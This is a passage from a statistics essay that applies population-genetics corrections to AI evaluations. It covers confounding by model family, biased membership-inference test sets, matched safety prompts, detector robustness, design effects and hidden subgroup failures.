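The adjustment can change a study's results without invalidating them. In a genome-wide scan of schizophrenia, *Comparison of multimarker logistic regression models* reports that adding components reduced the number of marginally significant results from 111 to 82, still more than expected by chance.

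### Mixed models

Mixed models come from fields such as cattle breeding, as *Genome-wide association mapping using mixed-models* notes, where large pedigrees make kinship impossible to ignore. The regression is

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + gᵢ + eᵢ, with Cov(gᵢ, gⱼ) = σ²_g Kᵢⱼ.

Here g is the part of the outcome that relatives tend to share, and e is independent noise with variance σ²_e. The researcher builds K, then finds the values of σ²_g and σ²_e that make the observed outcomes most probable. These values imply how similar two people's outcomes should be for a given kinship. The researcher then estimates β, giving less weight to differences that kinship already predicts.

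In genetics, g stands for the many variants that affect the trait but are not in the regression. Sul, Martin and Eskin (2018) motivate the method this way in *Population structure in genetic studies*, using strains of laboratory mice. For models, g would stand for everything else in their shared history that affects the behaviour.

In the earlier example of 100 models, each uploaded twice, K would be 1 for a model and its copy and 0 for all other pairs. A mixed model would then treat each model and its copy as one model, and the p-value would rise from 0.047 back to about 0.16. Adjusting for the first ten principal components would leave most of the duplication in place, because each of the 100 duplicate pairs produces its own component and all of these components are equally important.

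Schraiber, Edge and Pennell (2024), in *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes*, show how closely the two methods are related. If x and y are centred on zero, both estimates have the form

β̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼᵀx)(vⱼᵀy) / Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼᵀx)²,

where the sum runs over all the components and vⱼᵀx measures how strongly the feature follows component j. Ordinary regression gives every component a weight of 1. Component adjustment gives the first J a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. The mixed model gives component j a weight of 1/(σ²_g dⱼ + σ²_e), where dⱼ is its eigenvalue, a measure of how much of the resemblance in K it accounts for. If σ²_g and σ²_e are equal, a component with an eigenvalue of 9 gets a fifth of the weight of one with an eigenvalue of 1.

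Component adjustment therefore removes a few broad divisions completely but does not correct for fine kinship. The mixed model reduces the influence of every division, broad or fine, without fully removing any. It also assumes that a division affects the outcome in proportion to its eigenvalue. If two suppliers' training sets look much alike but one supplier's customers skip a safety step, the difference in failure rates will be far larger than the mixed model predicts.

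### Simulations

In *Accounting for Population Stratification in Practice*, Bouaziz, Ambroise and Guedj (2011) compared component adjustment with genomic control. They simulated cases and controls from real genetic data, with 5,500 background markers and different proportions of cases in each population. They tested one more marker at the 5% level in 2,000 simulated datasets per setting. With that many datasets, a valid test should have an observed false-positive rate between about 4% and 6%.

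| Simulated sample | λ | Genomic control | Logistic regression with five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese population | 1.002 | Correct rate | Correct rate |
| Mixture of two closely related Chinese populations | 1.009 | Too many false positives | At the upper limit |
| Utah residents of European ancestry and Tuscans | 1.065 | Too many false positives | Correct rate |
| Chinese and Utah residents | 2.711 | Too few false positives | Correct rate |
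| Five populations with African, Asian and European ancestry | 9.571 | Too few, and no real associations found | Correct rate |

By a common rule of thumb, a λ below 1.05 means no stratification. The second sample's λ is well below that, but the uncorrected test still gave too many false positives. One likely reason is that Bouaziz and colleagues made the tested marker differ between the populations, whereas λ reflects the typical marker. This puts genomic control at a disadvantage in the comparison, but a researcher who picks out forum text because it stands out faces the same situation.

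The number of components mattered only in the complicated sample, which had five populations. There, logistic regression with only one component produced too many false positives. Price and colleagues' version of the test, which subtracts the components from both the marker and the disease, needed more than ten components and lost considerable power.

Schraiber and colleagues tested a mixed model, which Bouaziz and colleagues did not. They first simulated two populations of 100 people that had drifted apart genetically. Ordinary regression gave more false positives as the populations diverged, while including a single component or using a mixed model controlled the rate. They then added an environmental difference that shifted the trait in one population. As the shift grew, the mixed model also failed to control false positives, and adding one component to it fixed the problem.

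The opposite happened with 20 populations of ten people each, related by a branching tree. The mixed model kept the false-positive rate near 5%, but ordinary regression did not, however many components Schraiber and colleagues tried. Geneticists with enough data and computing power now often add components to a mixed model, which handles both cases.

### The selection signal for height in Europe

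Northern Europeans are on average taller than southern Europeans. In the early 2010s, geneticists reported that alleles associated with greater height were slightly more common in the north, and that the pattern was too consistent to be the result of random drift. They concluded that natural selection had favoured tall people in the north or short people in the south. The signal grew stronger when they included thousands of markers whose individual associations with height were too weak to be significant, and many regarded the finding as the best example of selection acting on a trait through many small genetic changes.

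The effect estimates came from the GIANT consortium, which by 2014 had combined results from 79 studies and about 250,000 people of European ancestry. Each study had corrected for stratification separately, using its own sample. In 2019, *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Jeremy Berg and colleagues) and *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification in genome-wide association studies* (Mashaal Sohail and colleagues) repeated the analysis with estimates from UK Biobank, which had recruited about half a million people in a single country under a single protocol. The signal shrank sharply and in some tests disappeared.

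Both teams found that the GIANT estimates were biased along the north–south direction. GIANT tended to slightly overestimate the effect on height of alleles that were more common in the north. Most of the individual associations were still real, and the two sources broadly agreed on them. An earlier study of siblings had seemed to confirm the selection signal, but its estimates contained a computing error.

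Tiny biases could have such a large effect because of the way the test adds markers together. Let δₗ be the frequency of allele l in the north minus its frequency in the south, and βₗ its true effect on height. Leftover stratification adds a bias proportional to δₗ, so the estimated effect is βₗ + bδₗ for some small number b. The predicted difference in height between north and south is then

2Σ(βₗ + bδₗ)δₗ = 2Σβₗδₗ + 2bΣδₗ².

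Without selection, the terms βₗδₗ are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel, but the terms δₗ² are never negative, so the biases add up.

Suppose 1,000 independent markers each have a true effect of 0.02 standard deviations of height, in either direction, and a frequency difference of 5 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a predicted difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If stratification biases each effect by only 0.002, a tenth of its true size and too little for a test of any single marker to detect, the biases add 0.2 standard deviations, about three times the chance difference. With 10,000 such markers, the bias would be about ten times the chance difference.

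Berg, Sohail and their colleagues showed that the evidence for selection on height was much weaker than it had seemed, but they did not rule out such selection. The case also does not show that component adjustment is useless for its original purpose of testing markers one at a time.

A researcher could easily make the same mistake with training data. Suppose they estimate the effect of each of 10,000 words on harmful output, adjust for components, and then score datasets by adding up the effects of their words. If each estimate still has a small bias from the difference between suppliers A and B, these biases could add up and make A's data look far more dangerous than B's, even if no word has any effect. Checking the scores on the same collection of models would not help, because the data would contain the same bias. The researcher would need models from a collection assembled differently,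 just as UK Biobank provided a differently assembled sample for height.

### Model families as lineages

Biologists who compare species face a kinship problem as well. If all mammals have fur and a particular enzyme, and no reptile has either, thousands of species fit the pattern, but each trait may have arisen only once. Phylogenetic regression accounts for this by using a family tree and assuming that two species' traits covary in proportion to the length of the branch they share, from the root to the point where they split.

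Schraiber and colleagues show that this method and the genetic mixed model are special cases of one model. The two methods use the same regression equation and differ only in how they calculate the similarity matrix, so the same weaknesses appear in both. In phylogenetics, too, one large change on the branch leading to a whole group can produce a false association that the similarity matrix does not fully correct.

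Because the methods are equivalent, biologists can borrow components from genetics. Schraiber and colleagues did this when they reanalysed gene activity in 18 species of fungi, where an earlier study had looked for pairs of genes whose activity evolved together. As they added components, fewer pairs were significant, but a larger share of those pairs had proteins known to bind to each other. This suggests that the components removed more false associations than real ones. The improvement continued up to about eight components, a large number for 18 species.

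Fine-tuned models have a family tree of the same kind, and the whole family shares the features of the base model's training data. Suppose a base model has 50 fine-tuned descendants, and the correlation between the behaviours of any two of them is ρ. Their average then carries as much information about the family as 50/(1 + 49ρ) independent models. This is about 2 models if ρ is 0.5, and 1.2 if ρ is 0.8. Adding more descendants hardly helps, because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

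A feature that whole families share may be impossible to test when there are few families. Suppose three of six families have a feature in their base training data, and every model in those three fails the harm test while every other model passes. There are 20 ways to choose three families out of six, and two of them give a division this extreme, one in each direction, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. A chi-square test on 300 models from these families would still give an extremely small p-value.

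Bacteria are an even closer comparison than species. A bacterium reproduces by copying its whole genome, so a strain passes on its variants together. James, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Genome Phenotype Prediction with Machine Learning*, describe the consequences for 4,140 samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* with more than 1.2 million genetic features. Only 61 acquired genes and 82 mutations are known to cause resistance to the 16 antibiotics in the data, but a very large number of other features mark the same strains. They cite a finding that removing all the known causes from a predictive model hardly reduced its accuracy.

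Adjusting for kinship can't fully solve this. If every member of one strain is resistant, a mixed model attributes much of the resistance, including the effect of the gene responsible, to the strain. In 2016, Sarah Earle and colleagues proposed a way to keep this information in *Identifying lineage effects when controlling for population structure improves power in bacterial association studies*. They fit a mixed model and look for individual variants that are still associated with resistance. They then divide the kinship term g into components and test which components, and therefore which lineages, are associated with resistance. This lets them report a lineage effect even when they can't identify a variant. In 3,144 samples from four species, tested against 17 antibiotics, they recovered many known resistance mechanisms.

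Model researchers could report results in the same two parts. "Descendants of this base model fail more often" would be a lineage effect, which doesn't identify the part of the base model's history that is responsible. A claim about a particular feature would need evidence from within families or from several separate families. Resistance mutations are relatively easy to find because they often arise independently in different strains. The nearest equivalent for models is a public fine-tuning dataset that developers have applied to many base models. If models trained on that dataset fail more often than their relatives in most of those families, shared ancestry is an unlikely explanation.

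James and colleagues recommend testing predictions on strains left entirely out of the training data, so that a model can't score well just by recognising the strain. The regression on 92 language models likewise needs to be tested on model families that were left out when fitting it.

### Adjusting for base models in practice

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a common confounder. Their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of 4,576 models' scores on six benchmarks. The table's base-model column often lists another fine-tuned model, so they worked out the original base model from other columns, which they managed for 3,360 models. The resulting causal analysis covers more than 1,500 models.

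Earlier researchers had pooled all models and summarised their scores with a few principal components. They computed these components from the outcomes, whereas geneticists compute them from the markers. Across the whole leaderboard, three components explained about 97% of the variation, as if all the models shared the same three underlying abilities.

Jin and colleagues then calculated the components separately for descendants of the eight most common base models. On a scale where 0 means identical, the results for five base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen series were within 0.03 of one another, but Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model were at least 0.23 from those five. The difference also affected predictions. When Jin and colleagues hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B's descendants, they could reconstruct the missing scores more accurately from that family alone than from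 the whole leaderboard.

Jin and colleagues next looked for a causal order among the three abilities that would fit several model families. They found that general problem-solving influences instruction-following, and both influence mathematics. This order fitted four base models well, but the fit was worse when they added a fifth, Qwen2-7B. The claim that three abilities describe the whole leaderboard therefore narrowed to the descendants of four base models. They did not run the causal analysis with the families pooled, so it is unknown whether pooling would have changed the order.

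A small experiment by Jin and colleagues gives the order mixed support. They fine-tuned base models directly on an instruction-following benchmark to see whether mathematics would improve too. The mathematics score rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B. It stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B, even though its instruction-following score rose the most, from 12% to 50%. They also conclude that the effect is larger in Qwen models. Testing only one model family could easily have led to too general a conclusion.

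Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, keep the families in one regression and give each its own random effects. INCLUDE-2.0 is a set of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, with English translations. They wanted to know whether larger open models have a smaller gap between their accuracy in English and in the original language. For questions whose answers don't depend on the region, they fitted

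log-odds(correct) = β₀ + b_f + u + v + (β₁ + s_f) log P + β₂c + β₃c log P.

P is the number of parameters, and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The terms u and v account for differences in difficulty among languages and questions. The term b_f is family f's general advantage or disadvantage, and s_f allows size to help that family more or less than others.

Larger models were more accurate (β₁ = 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.73), and accuracy was lower in the original language. But the estimate of β₃, which measures whether this gap narrows with size, was 0.08, with an interval of −0.21 to 0.45. Romanou and colleagues conclude there is no reliable evidence of narrowing. The benefit of size varied between model families, from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma.

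They explain that without the random effects, the intervals would be too narrow. However, both published versions of their regression include the family terms, so we don't know how much these terms change the conclusions. The effect can be large in similar data, as Chen and colleagues found when they accounted for fine-tuning results that shared a dataset.

INCLUDE-2.0 has only six model families, four of them with just two models each, so its family terms give rough estimates of how much families vary. The regression allows the benefit of size to differ by family, but not the language gap. If some families are much better than others in languages other than English, the interval for β₃ may still be too narrow. The interval already includes zero, so widening it would not change the conclusion.

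### Building a similarity matrix for models

There is no standard similarity matrix for language models. The simplest approach is to build one from a family tree of documented ancestry, with one value of K for models that share a base model and a lower one for models that share only a developer. These values are hard to choose. Phylogenetic regression uses the length of the shared branch, but the amount of training is a poor measure of branch length for models. A base model may have been trained on trillions of words and its descendants on only a few million more, so the tree would treat them as almost identical, even though a few hundred examples can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. The researcher could instead estimate the values by measuring how similar the behaviour of related models is on other tests.

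Family trees of models also have gaps. Jin and colleagues could not identify the base model of 1,216 models on the leaderboard, more than a quarter of the total. Some models have several parents, because developers average the parameters of existing models or train a new model on another model's answers. Bacterial family trees have a similar complication, because strains exchange genes.

If the models are public, the researcher can compare their parameters. A fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to its base model, so this comparison can reveal undocumented ancestry. But it works only for models with the same architecture and size, so it can't show that two models with different architectures were trained on the same text.

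The closest equivalent of the genetic matrix would be one computed from training-data features with the same formula, K = ZZᵀ/M. Few developers disclose enough about their data to compute it. Where they do, the researcher should leave out the feature under test and any features that usually occur with it, for the reason Mai and Alquier give.

The models' own outputs are the easiest material to get, and Mansour and Heckel found that they carry traces of the training data. But the behaviour under study also appears in those outputs. If the researcher calculates K from answers to the harm test, models that fail will resemble one another because they fail, and the adjustment will treat the behaviour itself as kinship.

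In the extreme case, the first component is the failure score y. The other components are uncorrelated with it, so every vⱼᵀy that remains in the formula for β̂ is zero. The estimated effect is then zero for every feature, however harmful the feature is.

A partial overlap causes a milder version of the same problem. In the invented example, bad medical advice raises the failure rate by 16 points. Suppose the first component equals the failure score plus random noise, and the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance in the score that the advice doesn't explain. Adjusting for the component would reduce the estimated effect to a fifth of its true size, or about 3 points. This would look like a successful correction, because a suspicious association would have almost vanished.

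Prompts that have nothing to do with harm, such as requests to summarise a news story, are safer but not entirely safe. Training on forum text may change a model's style on every prompt, which would make models that share this feature look related. A researcher can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient matrix by choosing it before looking at the harm scores, and can repeat the analysis with a second matrix built from different information.

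If the test statistics for null features are still inflated after the adjustment, with λ well above 1, the adjustment is too weak and the matrix has missed some of the structure. An adjustment that erases every effect would also pass this check, so detecting one that is too strong requires a positive control, a feature already known to cause the behaviour. For example, the researcher can fine-tune a few models from each family on plainly harmful answers, add them to the collection and check that the adjusted regression still finds the effect at close to its full size.

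## Checking the evaluation set for subgroup effects

The prompts and documents in an evaluation set can also differ in source, template and year, and adjusting for suppliers and model families does not correct for these differences. Comparing a model's behaviour on two sets of items that differ in any of these ways can produce an association that has nothing to do with the training data.

Some designs avoid this problem. If all 200 models from suppliers A and B answer the same prompts, an unusually provocative prompt affects models with and without forum text alike. The problem arises when the items differ between the groups being compared. For example, a researcher may compare a model's answers on topics its training data covered with its answers on other topics, or compare two models that took different tests.

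### Membership inference and blind baselines

The best-documented case is membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted material or leaked test questions. A membership inference method, called an attack, gives each text a score, such as the model's loss on it, which tends to be lower for texts in the training data. Here the training-data feature is the presence of the text, and the behaviour is the model's low loss on it.

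A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member (a text from the training data) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another measure is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging, say, 1% of non-members.

In a clean evaluation, researchers train a model on a random part of a collection (the members) and use the rest as non-members. This costs too much for large language models, so many researchers collected both groups after the model's release. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 or later.

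*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested how well a classifier could identify members, the texts in a model's training data, without access to the model. For WikiMIA, Das et al. extracted the dates in each text and checked whether the latest was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack caught 43.2%. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, caught 94.7%. The paper's blind baselines matched or beat the best published attack on all eight test sets.

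| Test set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages from before 2017 | Pages from 2023 or later | Caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Older articles | Newer articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
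| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions translated into English | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
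| Project Gutenberg | Books added before February 2019 | Books added later | Caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of the margins are under one percentage point. The classifier's BookMIA result also depends partly on recognising authors and characters. Its AUC fell to 0.803, below the attack's 0.880, when no author appeared in both its training and test data. The attacks may detect some real memorisation, but these test sets can't establish that, because differences between the texts alone can produce high scores.

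Matching the groups on one property often left other differences. Both groups in the Gutenberg set contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had changed the text it adds to the start of each book, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". Even without such formatting, the blind baseline identified 16.6% of members. In LAION-MI, the two groups' captions were chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but a few members contained Russian letters or special spaces that the translation program was unlikely to produce.

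In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a bag-of-words classifier on six test sets collected after the models' release. Its AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA and at least 0.97 on the Gutenberg books, compared with the reported 0.74, 0.88 and 0.86 for the attacks introduced with these sets. Its AUC was lower on the other three sets, at 0.69 for arXiv papers, 0.61 for Stack Exchange posts and 0.60 for arXiv abstracts. Years were the most useful words on WikiMIA. After they cut the first and last tenth of each Gutenberg book to remove the added text, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because the newer files contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

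Random splits mostly solved the problem. On the official training and test parts of the Pile, the classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 for seven kinds of text. However, many test texts share passages with the training part, so Michael Duan and colleagues had released versions without the most similar non-members. Under their lenient rule, the AUC stayed close to 0.5 except for GitHub code, where it was 0.68. Under their strict rule, it rose to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code, because the non-members that remained after filtering were unusual, which recreated the difference between the groups.

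Meeus and colleagues then ran the published attacks on the lenient version, leaving out GitHub. None did significantly better than guessing against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The remaining overlap makes members harder to identify, but the result still suggests that much of the attacks' earlier success came from the test sets.

### Matching the groups in OLMo-Detect

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a matched test set for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The set covers nine kinds of text from three stages of training. They drew non-members (texts not in the training data) from the same sources as the training data and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with it (a token is a word or part of a word). Where the developers of OLMo 2 had kept only texts above a quality cutoff, the researchers took non-members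 from just below the cutoff and members from just above it.

They then searched for a set of members that was equal to the non-members in number, almost equal in total length, and as similar as possible in word frequencies. Where they knew the dates of the texts, they also matched the mean and spread of the dates.

The blind classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text. The highest average AUC among the 18 attacks was only 0.68. Two attacks reached it, one of which was Zlib, an old and simple method that compares the model's loss on a text with how much the text can be compressed.

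Most of the remaining signal came from problems written for mathematics datasets. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. Mathematical web pages and forum posts were no easier to detect than other text. One of the mathematics datasets was also easy to detect in the later OLMo 3 models, with AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00.

The blind check is not fully independent, because Shi and colleagues chose the members to match on word frequencies and then tested them with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. A classifier that also used word order or layout might still distinguish the groups.

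They also made a shifted version for seven of the nine kinds of text, with the same non-members but randomly chosen members. The largest increase in an attack's AUC was 0.42 and the largest decrease was 0.31. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of an attack based on the model's loss alone rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A mismatched test set can therefore make a method look better or worse, so subtracting a standard amount can't correct for it.

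### A procedure for harmful-output tests

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether forum text has made a model more harmful on the topics the forum covers. The test has 500 prompts on those topics and 500 on other topics. Some prompts ask the model to play a role and others are direct questions. The model gives harmful answers to 30% of the role-play prompts and 10% of the direct questions, whatever the topic.

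| Prompts | Role-play | Direct | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum topics | 350 | 150 | 105 + 15 = 120 | 24% |
| Other topics | 150 | 350 | 45 + 35 = 80 | 16% |

The 8-point gap comes entirely from the prompt formats. As with the two suppliers, it equals the difference in the share of role-play prompts (0.4) multiplied by the difference in the harm rate (20 points).

Researchers could adapt the checks from membership inference to tests like this one, although this is a proposal rather than an established protocol. Before running the model, they would train a classifier to predict each prompt's group from the prompt alone. They should test it on templates it has not seen, so that it can't succeed by memorising them. In this example, a classifier that uses only the format has an AUC of 0.70.

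A classifier given every word would separate the groups almost perfectly, because the topic is the difference being studied. The researcher should therefore give it only properties that ought to be balanced, such as format, length, date and source. A second classifier should predict harmful answers from the same properties to show which imbalances matter.

The next step is to report results by subgroup. Here the harm rate is 30% for role-play and 10% for direct questions in both groups, so the gap disappears. The researcher can also match the groups by keeping 150 prompts of each format from each group. To keep all the prompts, the researcher can instead weight each one by 1 divided by the estimated probability that a prompt of its format belongs to its group. Among prompts on forum topics, role-play prompts get a weight of 1/0.7 and direct questions get 1/0.3. Both groups then have a harm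 rate of 20%. Like the stratified tests for suppliers, weighting requires both formats in both groups.

After matching or weighting, the researcher runs the blind test again, preferably with a different kind of classifier. The researcher can also run the same prompts on a closely related model trained without forum text, if one exists. If that model also shows an 8-point gap, forum text is unlikely to be the cause. This comparison can reveal differences between the prompts that the researcher didn't think to give the classifier.

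Researchers can also write matched items from the start. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that a bag-of-words classifier predicted the labels in all 14 public safety datasets where they could score it, with AUCs from 0.70 to 1.00. They built new datasets from minimal pairs, which differ only in the part that determines the label. In one pair, a request for a printer that makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home becomes a harmless question about "stage money".

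Their pairs still contained some clues to which request was harmful. The language model that wrote the requests tended to use "never" in the harmful ones and "own" in the harmless ones. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Wu and Wei edited many of these pairs and reduced the difference to 7,377.

### Detectors that recognise the source

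A detector that grades answers can introduce the same problem into the outcome. Suppose a detector has learned that harmful examples usually look like forum posts. Models trained on forum text may write in that style, and the detector would then rate their harmless answers as harmful.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found signs of this in probes, simple classifiers that here used a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts. Many of the 18 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a prompt's dataset often determined its label. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from datasets used in training, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset entirely. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

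It is unclear how much of the drop comes from recognising datasets, since a held-out dataset may also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack. The gap was similar for datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, and removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin therefore does not claim that such features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting, did not close it.

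von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, changed the context directly. Their honest answers came from models told to be a helpful assistant, and their false answers from models told to be, for example, a flat-earther. A detector could therefore get every label right from the instructions alone. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same flat-earther instructions and did the same for 14 other roles. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of one published detector fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while another's barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. The instructions may not explain the whole drop, because the new context also made the honest answers less likely and contrary to what the model had been told to do.

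*False Sense of Security* (2025) replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, such as "bomb" with "bread", but kept the sentence structure. The detectors' accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, which suggests that they relied heavily on the form of the request.

A blind baseline can also provide evidence in a detector's favour. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for unsafe prompts had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On an independent set of prompts, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. The probes captured information that the text classifier did not, but their advantage depended on the test set.

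### Correlated prompts and the design effect

Similar test items can also be misleading. Suppose a benchmark inserts 20 different requests into each role-play script. A model that is susceptible to a script will probably fail on many of that script's requests, so the 20 results carry less information than results from 20 unrelated prompts.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters, which here are templates. If each score has variance σ², the total score for m independent prompts has variance mσ². For m prompts from one template, the variance is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

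1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 345 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys. If 20% of the 1,000 answers are harmful, the 95% interval widens from 17.5%–22.5% to 15.8%–24.2%.

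More prompts from the same templates add little information. Expanding the benchmark from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts by using 100 prompts for each of its 50 templates gives the information of about 459 independent prompts. Adding 200 new templates with 20 prompts each instead gives about 1,724. For the same reason, 50 descendants of one base model could provide only limited information about their family.

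*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeated grading can add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

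Published reports do not always give enough information to make this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The developers sampled five answers per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harmful answers, which is what matters to users.

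When templates differ in size, clustered standard errors are more convenient. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of prompts, s is a prompt's score and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same template. If prompts from one template tend to score high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. The result can be much too small when there are only a few templates.

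When researchers compare models on the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers every model's score, so the shared difficulty cancels. *Who Gets Named* therefore warns that the ordinary design effect would correct in the wrong direction here. Researchers can instead calculate the difference between two models' scores on each prompt, then use clustered standard errors for those differences.

The design effect has the same form as the inflation that kinship produces in genetics. Researchers need a record of which prompts belong together to calculate the design effect, but not to apply genomic control.

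Neither correction changes the estimate. In the example with two prompt formats, the 8-point gap has an ordinary 95% interval of 3.1 to 12.9 points. A design effect of 2.9 widens it to −0.4 to 16.4, which includes the true difference of zero. But with ten times as many prompts in the same proportions, and ten times as many templates, the corrected interval would be 5.3 to 10.7, which excludes zero and would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Only balancing the formats or adjusting for them removes the bias.

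### Averages that conceal a failing subgroup

Hidden stratification means that a system with good average results performs much worse on some subgroup. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* reports that these performance differences can exceed 20% in medical image analysis, particularly for rare subgroups. Large subgroups dominate the average, and evaluators can't find the failing subgroup unless they have recorded which images belong to it.

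Averaging over the whole evaluation set can hide the effect of a training-data feature. Suppose bad medical advice in the training data raises a model's rate of harmful answers from 4% to 60% on medical prompts but has no effect on others. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are medical, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 6.8%. A researcher who looked only at the average could dismiss an effect that would be serious for anyone asking about medicine.

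In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the average safety score was 73.2%. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none gave safe responses to most prompts about privacy and impersonation. Fomin's detector averaged 81.8% accuracy on held-out datasets, but caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in one of them, HarmBench.

Sometimes the important subgroup consists of users. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), graders who didn't know a user's circumstances gave higher safety scores than graders who did, especially for answers to highly vulnerable users. The study recommends reporting results separately by level of vulnerability. Evaluators can't detect this kind of failure from a list of prompts with no information about who is asking.

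Small subgroups give imprecise results. If the 50 medical prompts come from five templates with ten prompts each, and the correlation is again 0.1, they are about as informative as 26 independent prompts. The interval around a 60% harm rate is then roughly 41% to 79%. Researchers should therefore write extra templates for the subgroups where a failure would do the most harm. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms, so researchers should choose the subgroups before seeing the results.

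## Testing an association by changing the data and retraining

Balancing the prompts and adjusting for supplier or model family remove only the differences that a researcher has thought of and can measure or estimate. Random assignment also addresses the differences that these methods miss. Family studies in genetics use the random passing of alleles from parent to child as a natural experiment, and model developers can run a deliberate experiment by changing the training data and retraining.

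### Parents, children and siblings

Richard Spielman, Ralph McGinnis and Warren Ewens proposed the transmission disequilibrium test (TDT) in 1993. The researcher recruits people with a disease and reads the alleles of each person and both parents. A parent with alleles A and a passes on each with probability one half. The allele the parent did not pass on serves as the control. Both alleles come from the same parent, so they can't differ in ancestry.

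Parents with two copies of the same allele provide no information, so the researcher leaves them out. If b of the remaining parents passed on A and c passed on a, the statistic is

TDT = (b − c)² / (b + c).

*Rank-based genome-wide analysis reveals the association of Ryanodine receptor-2 gene variants*, a study of childhood asthma, gives the test in this form. If there is no effect, the test statistic follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. If 62 of 100 such parents passed allele A to a child with the disease and 38 passed allele a, the statistic is 24²/100 = 5.76, with a p-value of about 0.016.

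If a sample combines two populations, and both A and the disease are more common in one of them, an ordinary case-control study would link A to the disease. But a parent with one A and one a passes on A half the time in both populations, so b and c should be equal however the researcher mixes the populations.

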